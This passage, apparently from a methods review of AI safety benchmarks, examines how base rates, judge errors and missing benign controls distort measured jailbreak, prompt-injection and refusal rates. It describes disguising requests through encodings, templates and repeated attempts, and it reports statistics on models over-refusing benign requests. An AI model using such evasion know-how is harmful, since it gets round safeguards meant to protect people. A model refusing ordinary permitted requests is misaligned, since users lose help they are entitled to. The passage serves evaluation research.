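A few hundred benign cases are too few to show that most alarms will be correct when harm is rare. If a filter raises no false alarms in 300 cases, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on its false-alarm rate at about 1%. If the filter detects 95% of harmful cases and the base rate of harm is 0.1%, as few as 8.7% of its alarms could be correct.

For a precision of at least half, correct alarms must be at least as common as false ones, so the false-alarm rate f can be at most pd/(1 − p), or 0.095% in this example. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,150 benign cases if none causes a false alarm, or about 5,000 if one does. Showing a precision of at least 90% takes about 28,000 benign cases with no false alarms.

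The number required is roughly 3/(pd), so it grows as harmful cases become rarer. At a base rate of one in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 31,500 clean cases to show a precision of 50%. The detection rate has less effect. If it were 80% instead of 95%, the requirement at a base rate of 0.1% would rise only from 3,150 to about 3,740. An evaluator interested in precision should usually put more effort into testing benign cases than into measuring the detection rate more exactly. The benign cases should come from the system's ordinary traffic.

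### What the overall firing rate reveals

An evaluator can learn a lot about false alarms without labelling any cases. Let q be the share of all traffic on which the system fires:

q = pd + (1 − p)f.

Since pd can't be negative, f is at most q/(1 − p). Precision is pd/q, which is at most p/q because d can't exceed 1.

The example filter fires on 1.094% of messages (q) when the base rate (p) is 0.1%. Someone who knew only these two figures could calculate that its false-alarm rate is at most 1.095% and its precision at most 9.1%. The actual values are 1% and 8.7%. The false-alarm rate must also be at least (q − p)/(1 − p), or 0.995%, because even if the filter caught every harmful message, the remaining alarms would be false. These two figures therefore determine the false-alarm rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

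We can infer almost nothing about the detection rate from an overall block rate of 1.094%. The filter might catch every harmful message or none of them, and false alarms could make up the rest. A very low block rate does limit the detection rate, which is at most q/p, the share of messages blocked divided by the share that are harmful. A filter that blocks 0.05% of messages when 0.1% are harmful must therefore miss at least half of the harmful ones.

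These limits help combine a one-sided test with deployment data. A company could measure detection on a harmful-only benchmark, count how often its filter fires in real use, and reasonably estimate the false-alarm rate without a benign test set. But it would need good evidence that harmful cases are rare. If the base rate could be as high as 1%, the same firing rate would be consistent with a false-alarm rate as low as 0.09% and a precision as high as 91%.

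### From attack success rates to expected harm

The base rate also affects how many harmful cases get through. In N cases, the expected number of misses is Np(1 − d). The example filter misses 50 harmful messages per million when the base rate is 0.1%, and 5,000 when it is 10%.

For a model, an evaluator can use the attack success rate as the miss rate if real harmful requests resemble those in the benchmark. An attack success rate of 3% means 30 harmful answers per million requests if one request in 1,000 is such an attack, and 1,500 if one in 20 is. Without the base rate p, an evaluator can't tell from a low attack success rate whether harmful answers will be few or many. A model with a 20% attack success rate can produce fewer harmful answers than a model with a 1% rate if it receives far fewer harmful requests.

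*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 210 safety benchmarks, does this calculation for 20 models. It takes refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and uses WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to estimate how common each kind of request is. For each category, it then multiplies the share of requests a model didn't refuse by the category's share of real queries.

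Llama 3 Instruct 8B refused requests for sexual content and requests about violence and extremism at almost the same rate on the benchmark, 80% and 79%. But sexual content made up 5.93% of WildChat queries, while violence and extremism made up 0.79%. Per million queries, the model would therefore fail to refuse an estimated 11,700 sexual requests and 1,600 violent or extremist ones. DBRX Instruct refused only 16% of requests about violence and extremism, but the estimate for these was still just 6,600 per million.

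These figures estimate how often users make requests that the model doesn't refuse, which may differ considerably from how much harm results. A response that isn't a refusal may still be safe, and requests in real conversations may be milder than the benchmark's prompts in the same category. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is not a representative sample and say they want to show a general pattern, not produce precise estimates. A rare harm can also be much more severe than a common one, as they point out, so seven times as many sexual requests doesn't mean seven times as much harm.

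The study also accounts for severity in a second calculation, which estimates what copyright violations might cost a chatbot platform with 3.65 million queries a year. About 1% of WildChat queries matched known jailbreak patterns, and GPT-4 Turbo had an attack success rate of 0.6% on copyright requests in one benchmark. Multiplying the number of queries by these two rates gives about 219 failures a year. If 0.2% of failures led to a legal penalty averaging $31,591, the expected cost would be about $14,000 a year. The study rounds each factor to roughly the nearest power of ten and gets about $10,000.

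The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Yu and colleagues had no figure for how many jailbreaks concern copyright, so they assumed that all of them do. They also estimated the chance of a penalty by dividing the number of copyright lawsuits by the number of online takedown notices. The damages in their data range from about $345 to $2.9 million, even after leaving out the extremes. Still, the calculation shows which numbers are missing. The benchmark supplies only the 0.6%, and most of the uncertainty is in the other factors.

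Expected harm also grows with the number of users, which is a reason not to rank models by it. For example, Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on conversations with teenagers about suicide attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both responded inadequately 12.5% of the time. The study estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol had 46,200 such conversations a month and Claude Sonnet 5 had 2,300, mainly because more teenagers use ChatGPT. A regulator might reasonably worry more about GPT-5.6 Sol, but these figures give a teenager no reason to prefer Claude Sonnet 5.

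### Repeated attempts

People who fail can try again, which raises the expected harm. If each attempt succeeds with probability a, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − a)^k. After 100 attempts, this chance is about 63% if a is 1%, about 95% if a is 3%, and about 99% if a is 5%.

Measured success rates rise with more attempts, but more slowly than the formula predicts. The figures below are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The figures for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, as reported in Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The figures for the older Claude Opus 4.5 come from a different benchmark, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

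| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

A likely reason is that some requests are much easier to get through than others. Suppose one request in ten succeeds 10% of the time and the other nine never succeed. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts at each request, only about 10% of the requests will have succeeded, not the 63% given by the formula. If attackers don't improve with practice, the formula overestimates the result whenever the chance of success differs between requests. An attacker who learns from each refusal could exceed the formula's estimate.

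*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models these differences by assuming that success rates across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under this model, the share of requests that still haven't succeeded after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is smaller when more requests almost never succeed. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error below 2 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method.

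Feng and colleagues also found that one attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth. A ranking based on single attempts may therefore be wrong for persistent attackers. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting success at a number of attempts fixed in advance, as Ulurmak and Kurban recommend in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). That number should match how many attempts a real attacker could make.

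Retries can also help the defender if an alarm does more than block the message. Suppose a company suspends any account after its first alarm. An attacker with a 5% chance of avoiding the example filter gets about one attempt, on average, before losing the account. But the same policy would suspend 63% of innocent users within 100 messages, because each of their messages has a 1% chance of a false alarm.

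### When a low-precision safeguard is worth having

A safeguard can be worthwhile even if most of its alarms are false. Let L be the cost of a missed harm and C the cost of a false alarm. If a case has probability r of being harmful, letting it through has an expected cost of rL, and firing on it has an expected cost of (1 − r)C. Firing is cheaper when

r > C/(L + C).

Across all alarms, r is the precision. At a precision of 8.7%, the example filter is worth having if a missed harm is more than about 10.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

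Suppose each alarm sends a message to a reviewer, a false alarm wastes $5 of the reviewer's time, and a missed harm costs $10,000. The threshold is 0.05%, far below 8.7%. Per million messages, the filter prevents $9.5 million of harm at a cost of about $50,000 in false alarms. Now suppose the filter blocks customers outright, each false alarm loses $50 of business, and a missed harm costs only $200. The threshold is 20%, and the filter prevents $190,000 of harm at a cost of about $500,000. The company would be better off without it, even though its error rates are the same in both cases. (All these costs are invented.)

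Pollanen's main example is pretrial detention, where false alarms are very harmful. American courts use risk scores when deciding whether to jail people before trial. In most places, between 2% and 5% of defendants are arrested for a violent felony before trial if released. Pollanen estimates that existing tools are 2 to 6 times as likely to flag these defendants as the others. At a base rate of 3%, this gives a precision of between 6% and 16%. If a tool is 4 times as likely to flag them, its precision is 11%, so jailing everyone it flags would mean jailing about eight people unnecessarily for each violent offence prevented. Pollanen uses a precision of 50% as a benchmark, by analogy with the legal standard of "more likely than not". Under the cost rule, that treats an unnecessary detention as just as bad as a violent offence.

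The rule assumes that an alarm on a harmful case prevents all the harm. If half of the blocked attackers get what they want elsewhere, the benefit halves and the example filter needs L to be at least 21 times C. The damage a false alarm does can also change with the number of alarms. If reviewers start ignoring alarms, as Axelsson feared, each additional false one makes them more likely to overlook a real one.

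Doing better than no safeguard is also a low standard, so a company should compare a safeguard with the others it could have. If a missed harm costs $10,000 and a false alarm costs $5, even blocking every message would be better than blocking none. Per million messages, it would cost about $5 million in false alarms but prevent $10 million of harm. The example filter is much better than either, because its misses and false alarms cost about $550,000 in total.

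The same caution applies to adjusting a filter's threshold. Suppose a more sensitive setting raises detection from 95% to 96% and false alarms from 1% to 4%. Per million messages, it catches 10 more harmful ones and adds 29,970 false alarms, so only 0.03% of the extra alarms are correct. This is below the 0.05% needed to break even, and the change would cost about $150,000 to prevent $100,000 of harm. The filter as a whole would still appear very worthwhile, because its overall precision would be 2.3%.

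Engineers can also reduce the burden of false alarms by changing how they respond. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive and that ignoring them makes the detector useless, so it studies policies of waiting before responding. Engineers can also run a second check on the cases that trigger the first. If the second check keeps 90% of the correct alarms and 5% of the false ones, 855 correct and about 500 false alarms would remain from the original 10,940. Precision would rise from 8.7% to 63%, while overall detection would fall from 95% to 85.5%. The second check has to use different evidence to work this well, since a similar filter would probably make the same mistakes.

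### When nobody knows the base rate

Evaluators rarely know the base rate before a system is in use. Axelsson called the figures in the intrusion example subjective and hoped that later work would measure them. Ho and colleagues recommend reporting precision across a plausible range of base rates, as their table does. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors designed to predict misbehaviour, calculates precision at an assumed base rate instead of the one in its test set.

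Another approach is to report the base rate at which the decision would change. The example filter reaches 50% precision when the base rate p is f/(d + f), or about 1%. With the second example's costs, $200 for a missed harm and $50 for a false alarm, the filter is worth having if more than 0.26% of messages are harmful. With the first example's costs, it is worth having if more than about one message in 190,000 is harmful. A company unsure whether its base rate is 0.01% or 0.1% could still decide to use the filter under the first example's costs, because both rates are above that threshold.

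If an evaluator has measured both error rates, the firing rate can be used to estimate the base rate:

p = (q − f)/(d − f).

For the example filter, this gives (1.094% − 1%)/(95% − 1%), or 0.1%, which is the correct base rate. But when harmful cases are rare, the estimate is very sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate f. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.9% instead of 1%, the same firing rate would imply a base rate of 0.21%, about twice as high. Labelling a random sample of real traffic avoids this problem, though the sample must be large. Several companies have begun measuring misbehaviour in real use.

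An average base rate can also hide large differences within the traffic. Suppose 0.91% of messages are harmful in a part of the service that handles 10% of traffic, and 0.01% are harmful in the rest, so the overall base rate is still 0.1%. The example filter has a precision of 47% in the first group and 0.9% in the second. For this reason, Ho and colleagues suggest checking only at high-value decisions, such as large money transfers. If the company filtered only the riskier tenth of its messages, it would catch about 865 harmful messages per million messages overall instead of 950, and false alarms would fall from 9,990 to about 990. Attackers who discovered this could move to the unfiltered part, so the company would need to keep checking a sample of messages there.

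## Experiments on harmful-only jailbreak and refusal tests

Jailbreak studies often take their requests from public collections. HarmBench (2024) has 400 harmful requests in its test set and uses a trained classifier to decide whether an attack succeeded. JailbreakBench (2024) has 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on the same themes, but studies of attacks usually report results only for harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues used both halves of JailbreakBench, disguised the benign requests in the same way as the harmful ones, and compared how often models refused each kind.

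### The same disguise on harmful and benign requests

The study tested four open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Tülu 3, which are small by current standards at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model received all 200 requests in plain text and again in an encoded form that kept the same meaning. The template for the encoded requests was short and included a statement that the text was encoded. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, judged whether each response was a refusal.

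| Model | Plain, harmful refused | Plain, benign refused | Harm gap | Encoded, harmful refused | Encoded, benign refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 81 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 79 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 37 | 91% | 63% | 28 |

A harmful-only test of the encoded requests would give all four models similar scores, between 91% and 99%, although their scores on the plain-text requests differ by as much as 57 points. The 8-point range on encoded requests is probably not pure chance. When Zhang and colleagues simulated four identical models answering the same requests, the scores typically differed by 4 points, and by more than 7 only about 5% of the time. But an 8-point range is too narrow to rank the models with much confidence, and a harmful-only test would not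 show that their refusal rates on benign requests differed by as much as 69 points.

Llama refused 99% of both harmful and benign encoded requests, so its harm gap, the difference between the two refusal rates, fell from 82 points to zero. Qwen's refusal rate on the harmful requests was 8 points lower, but it kept a gap of 61 points. Someone who saw only the harmful results would conclude that Llama was slightly safer and couldn't know that it refused benign requests just as often.

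Mistral's results on harmful requests are even more misleading. Encoding the requests raised its refusals of harmful ones from 38% to 91%, but also raised its refusals of benign ones from 1% to 63%. A test with only harmful requests would make the model seem much safer under attack. Its harm gap fell by 9 points, which could be due to chance. The harm gaps of the other three models fell by more than chance would explain.

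A model might also refuse more benign requests because it understands fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues checked this by asking the models to decode and restate the requests. Three models did about equally well on harmful and benign requests. Tülu 3 restated 88% of the harmful ones and 78% of the benign ones, a difference too small to explain its results. The harmful requests were also longer on average, but matching the two sets by length changed each model's gap by at most 2.4 points.

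### Separating the template from the encoding

The encoded requests had different characters from the plain ones and also came in a template. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a third condition, in which they put a plain-text request in a template that described it as encoded. These results come from a separate run, so some figures differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Harm gap, plain | Harm gap, template only | Harm gap, encoded |
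|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 16 | −1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82 | 80 | 55 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 80 | 52 | 43 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 48 | 27 |

The template caused most of the reduction in Llama's and Tülu 3's gaps. Llama refused 10% of benign requests in plain text, but 83% of the same readable requests when the template surrounded them. The template made almost no difference to Qwen, whose gap shrank only when the characters changed. Mistral's gap seemed to grow with the template alone, though this could be chance, and it shrank once the text was encoded.

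A study that compared only plain and encoded requests would have attributed the whole loss to the encoding. If it had also left out the benign requests, it would have found no loss in Llama, which refused 93% of harmful requests in plain text, 99% in the template and 98% when encoded.

### How training changed Tülu 3

Tülu 3's developers published a copy of the model after each of three stages of training. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. The second, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. The third is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Since all three copies have the same base model, differences between them come from the training.

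| After | Plain, harmful refused | Plain, benign refused | Harm gap | Encoded, harmful refused | Encoded, benign refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 45% | 55 | 99% | 79% | 20 |
| Preference optimisation | 96% | 17% | 79 | 90% | 61% | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning | 96% | 16% | 80 | 94% | 48% | 46 |

Between the first and last copies, the harm gap on encoded requests rose by 26 points (95% confidence interval 14 to 38). Refusals of harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%. The model's behaviour changed on only five harmful requests, always from refusing to not refusing, which is not quite enough to rule out chance (p = 0.06). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the standard metric does not detect the improvement.

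The harmful-only result still correctly shows that training did not make the model better at refusing encoded harmful requests, and may have made it slightly worse. The improvement came entirely from benign requests, where refusals fell by 31 points. With more prompts, a harmful-only test might have confirmed the 5-point fall in refusals of harmful requests, and a developer who saw only that result would think training had made the model less safe.

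Training also barely changed the effect of the encoding. The encoded gap was 35 points smaller than the plain one after fine-tuning and 34 points smaller at the end of training, because both gaps had grown by about the same amount. Zhang and colleagues had concluded from an earlier analysis, without plain-text results, that training was gradually repairing the damage done by the encoding. They withdrew this claim when the plain-text results showed that the model had become less likely to refuse benign requests in general. A test of disguised benign requests therefore also needs a comparison with the same requests in plain text.

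### How far the results extend

Zhang and colleagues tested four small open models, so their results can't show how common the problem is among leading systems, and they make no claim about those. They also chose their encodings and set their thresholds using the same 200 requests on which they report results. With 100 requests of each kind, they consider differences below about 15 points hard to distinguish from chance.

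The comparison of all four models depends on one encoding. Of the seven that Zhang and colleagues examined, only one other passed their checks on more than one model, and it gave different results:

| Model | Second encoding, harmful refused | Second encoding, benign refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 41% | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86% | 9% | 77 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 44% | 6% | 38 |

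Llama therefore lost its harm gap completely under only one encoding, and Qwen lost very little of its gap under the second. Mistral couldn't decode the second encoding and refused every request, so it would have scored perfectly on a harmful-only test.

Refusals of harmful requests were also near their maximum under the main encoding, so models had little room to differ. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the encoding made models treat the two kinds of request alike or just pushed refusals of harmful requests up to a ceiling. The second encoding avoids the ceiling, and the three models' results on harmful requests differ. Llama scores 15 points higher than Tülu 3 on these requests, but Tülu 3's harm gap is 20 points larger. A harmful-only ranking can therefore be misleading even when no model is close to 100%.

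The judge was told to count a response as a refusal if it was irrelevant or only repeated the request, so many of the recorded refusals did not actually decline the request. Two other language models checked a sample and classified 63% and 49% of the judge's refusals as irrelevant responses or repetitions. Leaving out the responses that only repeated the encoded text barely changed the gaps under the main encoding. Still, an irrelevant response shows only that the model failed to answer, not that it recognised the request as harmful and declined.

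One could also argue that a model should refuse all disguised text, because few people have an honest reason to send it. If a model refuses harmful and benign requests equally often, the share of its refusals that are correct equals the share of requests that are harmful. If 95% of the people who send encoded text want something harmful, 95% of Llama's refusals are correct even though its harm gap is zero. If only half do, half of its refusals are wrong. Zhang and colleagues take no position on this argument and did not measure who sends such text, so their study can't settle whether Llama's behaviour is a fault. Without the benign results, a developer wouldn't know that Llama refuses both kinds of request equally often.

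### A control that later studies dropped

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, also tried each of their attacks on one harmless question. They noticed that Claude v1.3, which resisted role-play attacks, also refused the harmless question when it was presented as role-play. They scored this question by whether the model answered it correctly, and one question is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

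Later studies mostly left out benign controls. Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that transform the text of a request, including *Jailbroken*, and found only one that reported how often models wrongly rejected transformed benign requests. In that paper, Handa and colleagues (2025) rewrote 50 harmful requests to make them safe and put them through five ciphers. In the worst case, 40% of the safe requests were wrongly rejected. The over-refusal suites XSTest and OR-Bench don't measure this error because their benign prompts aren't transformed.

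Running all the conditions on one model took Zhang and colleagues 20 to 75 minutes on a single graphics processor, so computing time doesn't explain the omission.

The missing control matters for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a recent industry benchmark that tested eight open models on 264 harmful requests, first in plain text and then with eleven kinds of attack. On average, unsafe responses rose from 11.1% in plain text to 18.7% under attack. But three of the models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack.

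Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to understand the disguised requests, that the judge may have failed to understand the models' answers, or that the models may have recognised the attack and refused because of its form. The results can't distinguish between these explanations. Attacks that disguise the text produced some of the lowest rates of unsafe responses, and they suspect that models often couldn't read the disguised text.

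Testing benign requests in the same disguises would help explain why a model doesn't answer the harmful ones. If it answers the benign requests sensibly, it can read the disguise and doesn't refuse everything written that way. If it can restate them but refuses to answer, it is probably reacting to the disguise. Maple and colleagues recommend considering safety scores alongside capability scores, and they may test refusals triggered by an attack's form separately in future.

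### Scoring the same answers differently

Responses to harmful prompts are hard to score because someone has to decide which answers count as harmful. In 2024, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* reported that existing scoring methods greatly overstated the success of jailbreaks compared with human judgments. One reason was that attacks that got past a model's safety training often made the model less capable, so its answers were of little use to an attacker. The StrongREJECT scorer therefore rates answers on how specific and convincing they are, as well as on whether the model refused.

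Better scorers have not led to agreement. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took the prompts and scoring methods from five benchmarks and tried every combination on 13 open models. They generated each answer once and gave the same answer to all five scorers, so any difference in scores had to come from the scoring. These are the approximate results for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions:

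| Scorer | What it looks for | Answers marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Compliance that violates a usage policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

These scores don't all have to be wrong, because the scorers apply different standards. An answer that explains in general terms how data breaches expose private information may raise an ethical concern without containing harmful details. But two readers, one told that 12% of a model's answers were unsafe and the other told 97%, could draw opposite conclusions about the same answers. Even without the most lenient definition of an unsafe answer, the highest score is almost four times the lowest.

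The choice of scorer changed the results more than the choice of prompts for 8 of the 13 models. Changing the scorer produced a median standard deviation of 15.5 points in a model's unsafe rate, compared with 9.9 points for changing the prompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison only suggestive because their sample is small.

Rankings were more stable than scores, at least for the safest and least safe models. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, but one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine positions depending on the prompts and scorer. Agreement between benchmarks also varied with the kind of harm, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 for fraud and deception but only 0.29 for privacy. Which of two models appears to protect privacy better may therefore depend mostly on the benchmark.

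### Judges that mistake answers for harm

All five benchmarks in that study use harmful prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how often a scorer would flag a good answer to a benign question. Zhang and colleagues checked this for their own jailbreak judge, which is separate from the judge they used for refusals. The jailbreak judge labeled 61% to 70% of responses to benign plain-text requests as successful attacks, although those requests contained no attack. On harmful requests, its attack success rate was within one percentage point of the share of responses that weren't refusals. The judge was mostly detecting whether the model had answered, so Zhang and colleagues reported no attack success rates.

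Some of the alarms on benign requests may be justified. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) points out that many of JailbreakBench's benign prompts are borderline, including one that asks for an email requesting someone's login details. But none of the four models refused more than 16% of these prompts in plain text, so most of the alarms were probably unjustified.

A harmful-only test would probably never have revealed this judge's flaw. When a model refuses most harmful requests, a judge that flags every answer still produces a low, plausible attack success rate. With plain-text requests, the rate would be 5% to 8% for three of the four models.

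*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judgments of harmfulness with human ones. It attacked four open models using harmful requests from HarmBench and kept responses that StrongREJECT's automated judge had marked as harmful. People read 6,642 of these and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance, on average, on a balanced sample of the responses.

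These figures are for unusually difficult responses. The first judge had already flagged every one of them, so the sample contained none of the plain refusals that it had correctly passed. The near-chance accuracy therefore doesn't apply to jailbreak benchmark responses in general. The study is also one-sided. Nobody labelled the responses that the first judge had passed, so the results can't show how much harm that judge missed.

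A judge's false alarms distort results most when an attack makes many attempts and any flagged response counts as a success. One attack in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses, and its errors are independent, 10,000 harmless responses to a request have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before correcting for the judge's precision and the lowest afterward.

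The judge in the MLCommons benchmark also made many errors. On a set of responses labelled by people, it marked 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the benchmark's absolute rates as precise. The two error rates can't both hold for the benchmark as a whole. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of unsafe ones would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, but the measured rate under attack was 18.7%. The labelled responses were probably harder to judge than most. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the benchmark's results.

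### Which way the errors go

Zhang and colleagues list twelve defects in their own measurements. Six made models look safer than they were, including the lack of benign requests and the judge's counting of repeated text as a refusal. Another defect was a scoring rule that treated nearly perfect decodings as failures. Correcting it changed 328 results from "could not decode" to "decoded". The team had also adopted a check for repeated text but had not applied it to the Tülu 3 results. When they did, four of the nine encoded results failed. The results in the table above passed.

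Only one defect, the unreliable jailbreak judge, made attacks look more successful. Three others affected an attempt to detect harmful requests from the models' internal activity, and Zhang and colleagues withdrew that attempt. Two more defects were missing records.

Zhang and colleagues argue that broken safety tests tend to make models look safe, because a broken test finds no successful attacks and nobody looks for a bug. This is plausible for a developer checking its own model. Researchers presenting a new attack have the opposite incentive, and both *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that scoring errors exaggerated the success of attacks. A reader who doesn't know how the judge fails therefore can't tell whether a harmful-only score overstates or understates the model's safety.

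### What the harmful results still establish

Under the second encoding, Llama's refusals of harmful requests fell from 92% to 59%, and Tülu 3's fell from 95% to 44%. These are real losses of protection, whatever the results on benign requests. Neither chance nor errors in judging refusals can explain falls of 33 and 51 points on 100 requests. Two other language models checked the refusal judge and disagreed with about 5% of its verdicts in each direction.

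Tülu 3's detection rate was 44%, so its harm gap could be at most 44 points. The actual gap was 38 points. Llama's 99% detection rate under the main encoding was much less informative because it was compatible with almost any gap.

A fall in refusals doesn't establish how much harmful help the models gave. Measuring that takes a reliable judge. In the MLCommons results, the share of the eight models' responses to violent-crime requests that the judge flagged as unsafe rose from 1.6% in plain text to 16.7% under attack. If the judge wrongly flagged safe responses at even half the rate it did in the labelled set, its errors alone could account for the whole rise. People could settle this by reading a random sample of the flagged responses.

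## Benign-only refusal tests, and whether one error rate predicts the other

A model that answers every request gets a perfect score on an over-refusal suite. Mistral 7B came close in 2023, when Röttger and colleagues ran XSTest on it. It fully answered 98.4% of the safe prompts, but also 64% of the unsafe ones.

XSTest gives both figures because it includes 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. These are the results for the five setups in the original study, counting partial refusals as refusals. (A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation.)

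| Model | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 59.6% | 100% | 40 |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 29.6% | 100% | 70 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 1.6% | 36.0% | 34 |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 18.8% | 96.5% | 78 |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 99.5% | 91 |

Mistral 7B without a system prompt looks best by a wide margin on the safe prompts alone, but it has the smallest harm gap. Using only the unsafe prompts would be just as misleading about Llama 2, because they don't show that its system prompt doubled its false alarms.

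Later studies that use XSTest often leave out its unsafe contrast prompts. For example, *Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026), a study of jailbreak defences, uses only safe prompts from XSTest and takes its harmful prompts from other collections.

### How the suites are built

XSTest's 250 safe prompts are short questions written by hand, 25 of each of ten types. Some use words with two meanings, some ask about violence in video games, and others ask for private details about fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues say the last type is less likely to come up in real use, but it accounted for 13 of GPT-4's 16 full refusals, including one of a request for James Bond's social security number. Without that type's 25 prompts, GPT-4's full-refusal rate would have been 1.3% instead of 6.4%.

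XSTest soon became too easy for newer models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, automated the writing to get harder prompts in much larger numbers. They had a language model with few safety restrictions write up to 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, then rewrite each one into five prompts that sound harmful but aren't. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. This produced about 80,000 benign prompts, and the benchmark also includes about 600 harmful ones. A subset, OR-Bench-Hard-1K, contains about 1,000 benign prompts that at least three leading models had refused. Because the subset was chosen this way, it overstates the refusal rates of the models used to select it, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge.

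*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 16,000 model-written prompts in 44 categories. One model wrote a benign prompt that seemed harmful, another judged whether it really was harmful, and the first revised it in response. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test pool refused it and a final check found it benign. People then reviewed the 1,100 prompts in the test set and kept those that a model could answer safely given enough context. The other 15,000 are for training and come with model answers.

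Automatic labelling leaves some harmful prompts among the benign ones. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass their vote are harmful. The share among refused prompts can be much higher. Suppose a model refuses 3% of benign prompts and 90% of harmful ones. On a set with 1.8% mislabelled prompts, it would appear to refuse 4.6% of benign prompts, and about 35% of those refusals would be correct. Keeping only the prompts that several models refused would also raise the share of mislabelled ones, so a hard subset needs more careful checking than the full set.

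### What counts as a refusal

The measured false-alarm rate also depends on how the evaluator treats partial answers. For FalseReject, a judge model sorts responses into direct refusals, full answers and "safe partial compliance", which means engaging with the request while avoiding anything harmful. Mistral 7B fully answered 82.1% of the test prompts and directly refused only 0.5%. Its false-alarm rate is 17.9% if every partial answer counts as a false alarm and 0.5% if none does.

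Röttger and colleagues labelled XSTest responses by hand and then tried two automatic methods. For Llama 2 with its original system prompt, they labelled 59.6% of responses to safe prompts as full or partial refusals. A search for standard refusal phrases gave 48.4%, and using GPT-4 as a judge gave 36.0%. The phrase search also wrongly counted an answer about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because it began by saying sorry. But by all three methods, Llama 2 with its original system prompt refused the most safe prompts and Mistral 7B without a system prompt refused the fewest.

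### Different benign prompts give different rates

The same model can have a false-alarm rate of 3% or 69%, depending on which benign prompts it receives. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models on several prompt collections. The table combines their results for three models with Cui and colleagues' results on the hard subset.

| Benign prompts | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
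|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD (text openings from Wikipedia) | 2.8% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| XSTest, safe prompts | 7.6% | 6.8% | 8.8% |
| OR-Bench, full set | 11.1% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| ToxiGen, benign statements about social groups | 17.1% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| OR-Bench-Hard-1K | 69.3% | 31.0% | 80.0% |

The XSTest row corrects a published figure. Al Hasan and Biswas report 4.22% for Llama 3 8B, which matches 19 of all 450 XSTest prompts but no whole number of the 250 safe ones. They seem to have divided by the wrong total, so the table uses 19 out of 250. A different judge scored the last row, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large.

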